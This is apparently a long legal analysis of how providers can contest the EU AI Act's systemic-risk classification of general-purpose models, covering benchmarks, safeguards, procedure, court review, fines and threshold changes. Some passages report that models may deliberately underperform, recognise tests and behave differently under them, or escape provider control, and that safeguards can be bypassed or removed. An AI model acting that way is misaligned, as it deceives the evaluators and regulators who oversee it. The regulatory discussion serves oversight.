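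The researchers also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers may avoid a model with poor scores. This is less convincing for a rebuttal, because the provider sends its forecasts to the Commission confidentially, months before release, and can advertise much better results later. The Commission could then compare the two and reopen the case, but honest forecasts can also be wrong by several points. The provider would have more trouble explaining a large gap if it had to submit its trial results and forecasting method in March.

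Agent tests can understate a model's capability more easily than question-and-answer tests can, because results depend on the tools, the time allowed and the software around the model. This problem grows as newer indices replace multiple-choice questions with long tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues would require that the model have at least a command line, a way to run Python code and a file editor. Epoch AI takes the highest score a model achieved under any setting, and the Commission could do the same with a provider's results.

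It is unclear how well these measures would detect deliberate underperformance. The study recommends statistical analysis and whistleblower reports, but gives no figures on how often they would succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from normal use and may behave differently during tests. A low score could therefore be misleading even if the provider followed every instruction.

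Hints might help here too. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, accuracy rose smoothly as models received more of the solution. A model that kept failing even when given most of the solution, while others of its size succeeded, would warrant further investigation. The researchers designed the method for forecasting, so the Commission would first have to test it on models trained to underperform.

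## Arguing that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk

A provider can also accept that its model matches the most advanced ones and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The hypothetical provider would need this argument if its test results in August turned out much better than its forecast in March. Article 52 does not prevent a provider from making both arguments in one notification. Because the Commission might refuse to consider a new argument later, a cautious provider would include this one from the start.

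Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of high-impact capabilities. The word "although" would make no sense if every model with those capabilities presented systemic risk. Recital 112, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, also lets a provider show that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". In its guidelines, the Commission agrees that highly capable models typically present systemic risks but says that "there may be cases where this is not so". It gives an example of an argument that will fail, but no example of such a case.

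### The argument from safeguards

Most providers would probably point first to their mitigations, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or adding a filter that blocks harmful answers. In paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the European Commission rules out this argument for both existing and planned mitigations, reasoning that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same measures towards its duties under Article 55.

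There is good evidence that safeguards fail. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a test designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 hazard categories. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. Even a model that refuses 1,000 out of 1,000 dangerous requests could have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 failures per million such requests.

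People can also remove a model's safeguards. Recital 110 of the Act lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk (European Commission, *Recital 110*). If a provider publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model to stop refusing. Lawmakers expected some serious incidents to happen "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks" (European Commission, *Recital 115*).

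Accepting the argument would also undermine Article 55, because a provider that had built good safeguards would no longer have to maintain them. Nor would it have to run the evaluations or report the incidents that could show whether the safeguards still worked.

The provider's best reply starts from Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus left this definition unchanged. Under this definition, a safeguard that makes harm much less likely reduces the risk itself, perhaps to a level that is no longer systemic. If the provider trained the model to refuse, refusal is as much a characteristic of the model as its knowledge of chemistry. The Commission would not have to rely on the safeguards forever, because it already requires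 a provider to notify it again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, and those facts could include the safeguards.

This reply is persuasive for safeguards that are nearly perfect and very hard to remove. A court might find paragraph 40 too absolute for such a case, since Article 52(2) contains no exception for mitigations. For ordinary safeguards, the Commission has the better argument, because a provider that no longer has to test its model may not notice that the facts have changed. The hypothetical provider would also have to prove in March that its planned safeguards would work in October.

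It isn't always clear what counts as a mitigation. If the provider removes virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the subject, the removal is a measure to reduce risk, but it also limits what the model can do. The Commission has not said how it would treat such a case. The provider would have a stronger argument if it showed that the model stays weak at virology even when a user gives it the missing papers.

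### What could count as a specific characteristic

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the Act's definition of systemic risk into three elements. The risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers. A provider could therefore succeed by showing that one element is missing, but it would have to do so for every risk its model might pose.

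Having few users is weak support for a rebuttal, because the definition also covers foreseeable harm that does not depend on reach. If a model has only 500 users, one of them could still use it to design a pathogen. The number of users is also hardly a characteristic of the model. The hypothetical model will have no users when its provider notifies the Commission in March, and it could have millions a year later.

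Restricted access is more useful, because it affects whether a risk can spread. A model offered only to 20 hospitals, on the provider's own servers and with a ban on building products on it, has almost no value chain. Recital 110 includes "release and distribution strategies" among the influences on systemic risk. Under Recital 111, in the text from Mishcon de Reya, classification thresholds could also reflect how a provider places its model on the market. But the provider could open up access at any time, and restricting access is a common way to reduce risk, so the Commission might treat it as another mitigation. Restricted access also offers little protection if someone steals the weights or the model escapes its provider's control.

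Unusual inputs and outputs are at least real characteristics of a model. A model that only turns text into video cannot write malicious software or explain how to grow a virus. The European Commission observes in its guidelines that no other modality brings as wide a range of capabilities as language. But a leading video model could produce convincing false footage of a politician, and Recital 110 covers both false content and harm to democratic processes. Hacker and colleagues point out that even image models well behind the frontier have produced sexualised deepfakes. A general-purpose model that also designed genetic sequences would be even more unusual, but it would also be more dangerous.

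A provider has the most promising case when its model's strongest capabilities are all in harmless fields. Suppose a model equals the leading models at translation and literary writing but is years behind them in biology, hacking, persuasion and autonomous work. Systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities, and skill at translating novels does not help anyone attack a power grid. The provider would be relying on a limit of the model itself, which fits the wording of Article 52(2) better than an argument based on the number of users or the terms of access.

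Such models will be rare because abilities tend to rise together, as the benchmark results that Hobbhahn and colleagues analysed suggest. A much narrower model would not be general-purpose, so its provider would not need a rebuttal. The Commission could also object that a model that writes fiction well may be good at producing propaganda, or that a customer could train the model in biology. The provider should therefore test how much modest extra training improves the model's abilities in dangerous fields.

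### Do high-impact capabilities suffice?

The value of these arguments depends partly on whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the systemic-risk class. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, the class would include all the most advanced models, even one whose near-perfect guardrails meant it posed no systemic risk.

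They acknowledge that the wording of Article 51 seems to contradict their argument. Under the consolidated text of Article 51(1), a model "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", one of which is having high-impact capabilities. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore classifies a model as having systemic risk from the moment it has those capabilities. Recital 111 supports this reading, as it provides that a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks".

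The purpose of the procedure also favours the Commission. A provider can estimate compute and forecast benchmark results before training, but the risk depends partly on facts that emerge later, such as who uses the model and how. If the duties applied only once someone had shown that the model posed a systemic risk, they would start too late to cover the model's development.

But if capabilities alone decided classification, a provider that conceded them could never win, part of Article 52(2) would be pointless, and two of the three elements in the definition of systemic risk would have no effect on classification. Recital 112 suggests a way to reconcile the provisions. Under the recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model that meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities "should be presumed" to be one with systemic risk. Capabilities would then be enough to classify a model until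 its provider proved the exception. This seems the best reading because it gives effect to both articles.

The Commission treats the model as already belonging to the systemic-risk class, so the provider is seeking an exception, and courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that a provider that proves its case shows that its model never belonged to the class. Under their reading, safeguards could also count in the provider's favour, contrary to paragraph 40, and a provider that had failed to notify the Commission might argue that its model had never been subject to the systemic-risk duties. It would still have broken the duty to notify, because Article 52(1) ties that duty to capabilities alone.

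### Which risks the provider has to disprove

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks that are "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of that word. If a type of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, few would qualify, because older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. Large-scale discrimination and false answers could also qualify if the risk could come from any ability that advanced models have, including ordinary text generation. The researchers would prefer this broader reading, but they conclude that the Act covers only risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

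This conclusion helps providers, because they can set aside harms that older models cause to about the same degree. The Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A rebuttal should address all four, as well as the other types of risk the Code requires providers to consider, including risks to fundamental rights.

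A provider might argue that discrimination falls outside the definition of systemic risk because it has no significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues admit that the wording leaves some room for this argument, but they reject it. They see fundamental rights as part of that market's legal framework, and the definition expressly mentions those rights.

### Safety benchmarks as evidence

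Safety benchmarks measure whether a model produces harmful output or helps people cause harm. In an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that would classify models by a combination of their general capabilities and demonstrated harmful tendencies. The proposal is not the Commission's position.

The study does not make clear whether a model would need to meet both triggers. If both were required, a highly capable model with excellent safety results would stay outside the class, and its provider could win with evidence that paragraph 40 now excludes. If either were enough, the framework would only add models to the class. Vanschoren repeatedly stresses the need to find dangerous models that are not among the most capable, so a provider should not rely heavily on the study.

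Vanschoren proposes testing models in two tiers to limit costs. All general-purpose models would undergo inexpensive capability tests and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would also undergo targeted safety tests. A provider that concedes high-impact capabilities should expect its model to need the targeted tests.

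Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. A provider will therefore find it easier to show that its model is bad at hacking than that it cannot manipulate people. A survey cited in the study covers 144 safety evaluations, many of which examine only a narrow issue or use unreliable questions written by AI models. Fixed tests can also miss unforeseen harms, so Vanschoren considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable.

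A provider also has to separate the model's limits from its safeguards. Suppose its model answers 1% of dangerous biology questions, but answers 70% correctly once the provider removes the model's refusals and filters. These results show that the mitigations work but the dangerous capability is still there. The Commission will not accept working mitigations as grounds for a rebuttal. Only a low score without safeguards would support the claim that the model itself is harmless in this field. Vanschoren mentions work that already tests for biological and chemical risks in systems without guardrails.

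### Measuring reach

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who asks a chatbot a question but not someone who reads an AI-written article. The researchers propose that companies report each model's user count monthly if their models together have more than a certain number of users. N in the table is a minimum number of requests. The researchers don't specify it, but they would set it above one to exclude people who only try the model once.

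| Type of access | Proposed measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with registration | Registered users who send more than N requests | Few, since one account usually means one person |
| App or website without registration | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| Programming interface (API), through which other software uses the model | Account holders who make more than N requests | One account may serve an app with many users |

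If 40 companies use a model through its API, and one of them runs an app with 3 million users, counting only API customers gives a total of 40. The study would therefore also count the app's users. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because people often do not know which model they are using, and download figures because they are a poor measure of actual use.

They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users per company, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach might become relevant to a model's classification only when its total user count is in the millions. These are rough suggestions because little public data exists. The Act itself has a lower figure for business users. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That presumption applies in the designation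 procedure, so having fewer business users does not by itself rebut the model's systemic-risk classification.

The proposed measures would help a provider show that its model has too few users for certain harms to become systemic. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with political, social and cultural biases, which can gradually change public opinion when millions of people use the same model. They consider these harms less severe than the catastrophes that frontier capabilities could cause, but almost certainly already under way. Low reach makes such biases less important, but a single user could still use the model to carry out a cyberattack.

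User counts also don't measure how important each use is. The study leaves out models in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance, where a few users could be enough to cause widespread harm. Developers of open-weight models may struggle to count users accurately, because they cannot see how many people use their models through other companies.

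## How the Commission decides and what follows

After a provider files a rebuttal, the Commission assesses the arguments and accepts or rejects them. Article 52(3) sets out when it must reject them, but the Act does not describe the steps between the filing and the decision. In paragraph 36 of its guidelines, the Commission commits to following its own rules of procedure and established principles of EU law. For a provider, the most important of these is the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

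### From the notification to the decision

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision letter, and the provider can respond before the decision becomes final. The provider also has a right to see its case file, except for business secrets and other confidential material. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

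The draft letter is important to the hypothetical provider, which had only forecasts to offer in March. If the letter arrives in September, the provider can respond with test results from August. The provider may also learn from the letter, for the first time, which models the Commission considers the most advanced. If the Commission has used the model that scores 74 as its reference, the provider can explain why the model that scores 85 is the right comparison.

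Access to the file could be more contentious. Suppose the Commission knows from other companies' notifications that models of a similar design performed much better than their providers had forecast. That would be a good reason to doubt the hypothetical provider's forecast, but the evidence would contain many trade secrets.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. In those proceedings, named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents but cannot share them with the company that hired them. The regulation does not cover decisions on rebuttals, though a provider could ask for the same arrangement there.

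In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52 still sets no deadline for the decision, and the guidelines do not add one. The Charter requires only that the Commission act within a reasonable time. If the Commission does not respond, the request is neither accepted nor rejected. The model stays in the systemic-risk class in the meantime, so delay mainly hurts the provider.

If the Commission takes too long to decide, the provider can use Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which covers failures to act. The provider first formally calls on the Commission to decide. If the Commission has not taken a position within two months, the provider has two more months to sue. Even if the provider won, the court would only declare that the Commission should have acted, and the Commission could still reject the provider's arguments.

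Delays are plausible because the AI Office has limited staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Office employs more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit. The unit's staff also have to monitor the largest developers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the compute threshold within months. If many of their providers filed rebuttals with forecasts and scaling experiments, the unit would have a lot of material to review.

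The new regulation may also affect how providers count their own deadlines. Under its Article 12, time periods in the Act start on the working day after the triggering event, so a provider that approved its compute plan on a Friday would count its two-week notification period from Monday. But Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations and fine proceedings. It is therefore unclear whether the rule applies to notifications, and a careful provider would not rely on the extra days.

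### What each decision changes

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the model is classified as having systemic risk, and the duties apply from the date the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not from the date of the decision. A provider that put off its safety work while waiting for an answer would therefore already be in breach.

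If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, and the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision, according to paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models continue. A provider that has released its model under a suitable open-source licence also regains the exemptions it lost through the classification.

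Suppose the invented provider's pre-training run starts on 1 June and passes 10^25 FLOP on 30 July (day 60), and the Commission announces its decision on 30 November.

| Date | If the Commission rejects | If the Commission accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | The provider notifies and files its rebuttal | The same |
| 30 July | The systemic-risk duties begin | The same |
| October | The provider releases the model with the duties in force | The same |
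| 30 November | The duties continue | The duties end |
| Later | The provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks for as long as the model is in use | The provider notifies again if the facts change substantially |

Either way, the provider has to comply for four months, including the period just before release, when much of the evaluation work is done. It would avoid that work only if the Commission accepted its arguments before 30 July. A provider with a strong case therefore has good reason to file complete evidence in March and ask for an early answer.

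The Commission's view of those four months is open to challenge. If the provider has shown that its model never had high-impact capabilities, the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and it is hard to see why the duties ever applied. The Commission could answer that the presumption holds until it is rebutted, and that providers would otherwise ignore the duties in the hope of winning. That policy is sensible, but Article 52 does not provide that accepting a rebuttal takes effect only from that date. This would matter most to a provider that won its rebuttal and then faced a fine for the months before.

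### Keeping an acceptance

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision changes substantially, or once the provider knows that one will. The provider must also do so if it becomes known that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. In both cases the provider must send all the relevant information, and the Commission may change its acceptance to a rejection.

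Suppose the Commission accepted the invented provider's arguments because its model scored 72 and the reference model scored 85. The following March, the provider plans reinforcement learning that it expects to raise the score to 84. Although the training hasn't started, the provider should notify the Commission because it already knows that an important fact will change. An expected rise to 73 would hardly be a substantial change.

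In the guidelines, the Commission gives no time limit for this new notification, although the acceptance decision could set one. It also does not explain whether it would compare the improved model with the best models of the first March or the second. The later date seems more natural, because the provider is filing a new notification about a better model. Using that date would also help the provider if its rivals had improved in the meantime.

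It is also unclear when the duties begin if the Commission reverses an acceptance. The guidelines state that the model then "becomes" one with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties start with the reversal. The Commission might want to apply them from an earlier date if the provider had misled it.

The Commission can still designate the model later under the criteria in Annex XIII. If 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the invented model, the Commission could consider its impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its test scores were still mediocre.

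### Models that fall behind

Once six months have passed, a provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask it to reassess the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account and may reassess the model. If it keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

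Article 52(5) gives no such right to a provider whose model is in the class because of its compute. The omission is strange because models become outdated quickly. In three years the invented model may be far behind the best ones, but its training will still have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By contrast, a model that the Commission designated because it had many users could leave the class once those users had moved elsewhere.

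The difference may exist because designation is the Commission's choice, so lawmakers gave providers a way to ask it to reconsider. A provider over the compute threshold can already object when it notifies the Commission. But that chance comes before the model is finished, and the provider cannot argue that its model will be obsolete in three years, because the Commission compares it with the best models at the time of notification.

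A provider in this position could argue that no request is necessary. Article 51(1) classifies a model "if" it has high-impact capabilities, so a model that no longer matches the most advanced ones would automatically lose the classification. The wording allows this reading, and the European Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. But the compute presumption would still apply, and a provider that stopped complying without making a request would risk a fine if the Commission or a court disagreed.

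Asking the Commission to reconsider its earlier rejection is safer. EU courts have long accepted that substantial new facts can justify a request to re-examine a final decision, even where the law provides no procedure for it. Two years of progress by rival models would be a good example of such facts. The provider could also argue that the Commission should treat it like the provider of a designated model, because both are asking whether an old model still belongs among the most dangerous. A provider that never filed a rebuttal would have a weaker position, because the Commission would have no decision to re-examine.

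The best time to deal with the problem is before the rejection, when the invented provider could use its reply to the draft letter to ask for a review clause in the decision. The clause would apply after 12 months, or once five models on the market outscore the provider's by an agreed margin. The guidelines do not mention such a clause, and the Commission does not have to agree to one.

For many commercial models, the gap in the law will not matter for long, because companies retire them within a few years. It matters more for models with open weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded, and may want to keep offering an old model that costs it almost nothing. Raising the compute threshold might remove such models from the systemic-risk class, depending on how the Commission treated those already in it.

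### Going to court

A provider can challenge a rejection through an action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU. It brings the action before the General Court and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The deadline is two months from the day the provider receives the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. For a rejection received on 30 November, the last day would be 9 February. If the provider misses the deadline, the decision becomes final, and the provider normally cannot challenge it later if the Commission fines it for neglecting the duties.

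The provider cannot sue over the draft letter, which is only a step towards a decision. It should be able to challenge a rejection, because the Act gives providers a right to seek an exception and a rejection clearly affects their legal position. This should hold even if the Commission argues that the rejection merely confirms duties that already follow from Article 51.

The judges review some questions more closely than others. They decide for themselves what the law means, including whether "the most advanced models" means only the best three or all models near the top. They also check whether the Commission respected the provider's right to be heard and gave adequate reasons. On complex technical assessments, they leave the Commission a margin of judgment and normally intervene only if it has made a manifest error.

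Courts can still review the technical part of the decision. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusions. Suppose the Commission had rejected the invented provider's rebuttal only because the model scored 90% on HumanEval, a test on which most good models score about that much. A court could find that this score does not show whether the model is among the most advanced. If the Commission had instead chosen one respectable index over another and explained why, the judges would probably not overturn its choice.

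The EU courts would judge the decision on the evidence available to the Commission at the time, so later benchmark results would not count. They also would not annul the decision because of a mistake if the Commission would have reached the same result without it, as ByteDance found when it challenged its designation as a gatekeeper.

Suing doesn't suspend the provider's duties. Under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU, the president of the General Court can order interim relief if the provider has an arguable case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh the public's. Courts rarely treat financial loss, such as the cost of compliance, as irreparable. ByteDance asked for interim relief from its gatekeeper duties but failed to show urgency.

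Suspending the Commission's rejection of a rebuttal would not free an AI provider from its duties, because those duties come from the Act and not from the decision. The provider would have to ask the court for a temporary exemption, which is close to asking the judges to accept the rebuttal themselves. They would be reluctant to do that before hearing the case, especially if the model's alleged dangers included help with biological weapons.

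Winning in court might not help the provider right away. The court can annul the rejection but cannot replace it with an acceptance, so the Commission would have to decide again. Until it did, the presumption would probably still apply. The General Court ruled on ByteDance's designation after about ten months, but its ruling on the challenge by Opera's maker came more than two years after the Commission's decision on Edge. After a wait that long, an AI provider may have stopped selling the model.

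A competitor might also want to challenge an acceptance, as Opera's maker did when the Commission decided not to designate Edge. It would have to find out about the decision, which Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish, and show that the decision concerned it directly and individually.

### Fines and other powers since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to an overview by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself or through independent experts (Article 92), and ask a provider to take measures to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk (Article 93). It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

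The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% would be only €3 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the relevant provisions of the Act, ignoring a request for information or answering it badly, failing to take a requested measure, or refusing access to its model. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that the "relevant provisions" include procedural duties such as notification, and the Commission takes the same view of a failure to notify.

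The Commission might have difficulty fining a provider solely for a misleading rebuttal, because the fine for supplying deficient information applies to answers to a request under Article 91, and a provider submits a rebuttal voluntarily. The Commission could still reverse an acceptance that rested on false data. To avoid the problem, it could put its most important questions in an Article 91 request before deciding.

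The implementing regulation adds detail to these powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the regulation's date of entry into force as 10 August 2026. For an evaluation, the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without that rule, the provider could see which dangerous abilities the evaluators were testing.

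Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day the conduct ended if it was continuous. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

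If the invented provider released its model in October without any safety evaluation, expecting its rebuttal to succeed, the Commission could open fine proceedings before deciding on the rebuttal, because the duties already apply. If the case reached court, the judges would have more power than in a dispute over classification. Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they could cancel, reduce or increase them.

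A separate draft implementing regulation covers enforcement against providers of AI systems and does not govern proceedings about general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published in November 2026, concerns that draft.

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent letters titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office also expected all recipients to have checked by then whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, which involves estimating the compute used to train them.

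Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also wanted to know what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

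Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but confirmed that some develop the most advanced models. Other companies received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months, so a company that received none may still have models in the systemic-risk class. If a recipient does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

The requests concerned safety and copyright practices, and neither Mätzler nor Euractiv reports a dispute about classification. The Commission still has several ways to find models whose providers should have notified it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. The 60-member scientific panel had also held its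 first meeting. The panel can issue a formal alert if a majority of its members support it, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

### The missing list and the record of rebuttals

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A few searches in December 2026 did not find one. The Commission may have published it somewhere less visible, but a hard-to-find list is of little use to the companies that build on these models.

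The paragraph sets no date for publication, and it allows the Commission to protect trade secrets. Trade secrecy could justify leaving out a model that is still in training, since listing it would reveal its developer's plans to competitors. It is a weaker reason for leaving out well-known models that anyone can buy access to.

The number of notifications is also unknown. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice. It does not name the models or say how many notifications there were. The signatures identify companies rather than models, so they are a poor substitute for a list of notified models.

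The same searches found no publicly known rebuttal, whether pending, accepted or rejected, and no court case about one. Providers may have filed some confidentially. Even a complete list of models classified as posing systemic risk would not reveal successful rebuttals, because the models concerned would be missing from it, as would models below the threshold and models whose providers had never notified them. A lawsuit over a rejected rebuttal would be easier to notice, since the EU's Official Journal publishes a notice of each new action before the General Court.

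## How the threshold itself can be changed

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law within limits set by that law. The Commission's FAQ describes this as an exception, because most of the AI Act can be changed only through the full legislative procedure. A new threshold would change which providers must notify the Commission and which need a rebuttal to avoid the systemic-risk classification.

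### What Article 51(3) allows

Under Article 51(3), as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The reference to paragraph 1 is puzzling because only paragraph 2 contains a figure. Lawmakers may have regarded the "high-impact capabilities" in paragraph 1 as a threshold too. In that case, the Commission could add a benchmark score to the Act as a more exact version of the capability test.

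The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to the Commission. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by missing a legislative deadline to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would have to prove that an update had become necessary. A provider probably could not bring such a case, since companies can normally sue over a failure to act only if the missing measure would concern them closely.

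Under Recital 111, as published on euaiact.com, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This suggests that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would need updating if most models above it turned out to be ordinary. Under the same recital, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. The European Commission has mentioned that it could change the value or add thresholds.

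### From a draft to a new threshold

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure as it has stood since 27 July 2026. The Commission first consults experts designated by the member states and normally publishes its draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can enter into force sooner if both announce that they will not object.

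An objection to a delegated act requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Neither institution can amend the delegated act, so a government that wants a different threshold has to persuade the Commission before it adopts the act.

Suppose the Commission adopts an act on 1 February that raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical provider must still notify by 15 March, because the old threshold remains in force. If nobody objects or asks for more time, the new threshold can apply from early May, before pre-training starts on 1 June, and the model never comes under the presumption. If Parliament extends the objection period by three months, the new threshold can't apply until early August. The model passes 10^25 FLOP on 30 July, so its provider would have the systemic-risk duties for a few days.

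The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on the delegation at least nine months before the term ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end of the term. Either can revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force stay valid.

### What a delegated act cannot do

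Under Article 290 TFEU, delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and only as far as the law permits. The Commission therefore can't use Article 51(3) to redefine high-impact capabilities, weaken the duties in Article 55 or lengthen the two-week notification period. Article 52 gives no right to reassessment for models classified by compute, and the Commission can't use Article 51(3) to add one.

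The limits on changing the threshold are less clear. Lowering it to 10^23 FLOP would put almost every general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class, and a court would probably find that this figure does not reflect the state of the art. Replacing compute with a benchmark would also be risky, because the Commission has the power to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks, which is not the same as replacing one with the other. An exemption for small companies would have no basis in the paragraph. But Recital 111 allows thresholds to take account of how a provider will market its model and how many users it may affect, so a threshold that combined compute with reach might be lawful.

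### Models that are already in the class

Article 51(3) contains no transitional rules, so the Commission would have to write them into the delegated act. Without them, raising the threshold would leave it unclear how to treat models that fall between the old figure and the new one.

Suppose that, a year after the invented model's release, the threshold rises to 10^26 FLOP and the presumption no longer covers the model. The model does not automatically leave the class, because classification depends on capabilities, but the Commission would have to show those capabilities or designate the model. A provider that had never filed a rebuttal could stop performing the extra duties if it was confident that its model was not among the most advanced. A provider whose rebuttal had failed would still have a formal decision against it. The Commission should withdraw that decision on request, because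 the presumption behind it no longer applies, but the provider would be wise to keep complying until it does. The Commission could normally still fine a provider for breaches committed before the change.

Lowering the threshold would be harder on providers. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the version of the invented model with public synthetic data, which took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider would presumably have two weeks from the date of the change to notify the Commission and argue its case, even though it had been selling the model for months. Erben and colleagues mention a cutoff based on the date of development, which would keep old models out of the systemic-risk class but complicate the rules. They also want regulators to publish the range in which they expect the threshold to move. Otherwise, the rules could change without warning during a training run.

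Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also affect companies that modify a model without knowing its original training compute. Their cutoff is a third of the threshold, so it would rise to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the Commission kept the same fraction.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have used the power, or published a draft, by early December 2026. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

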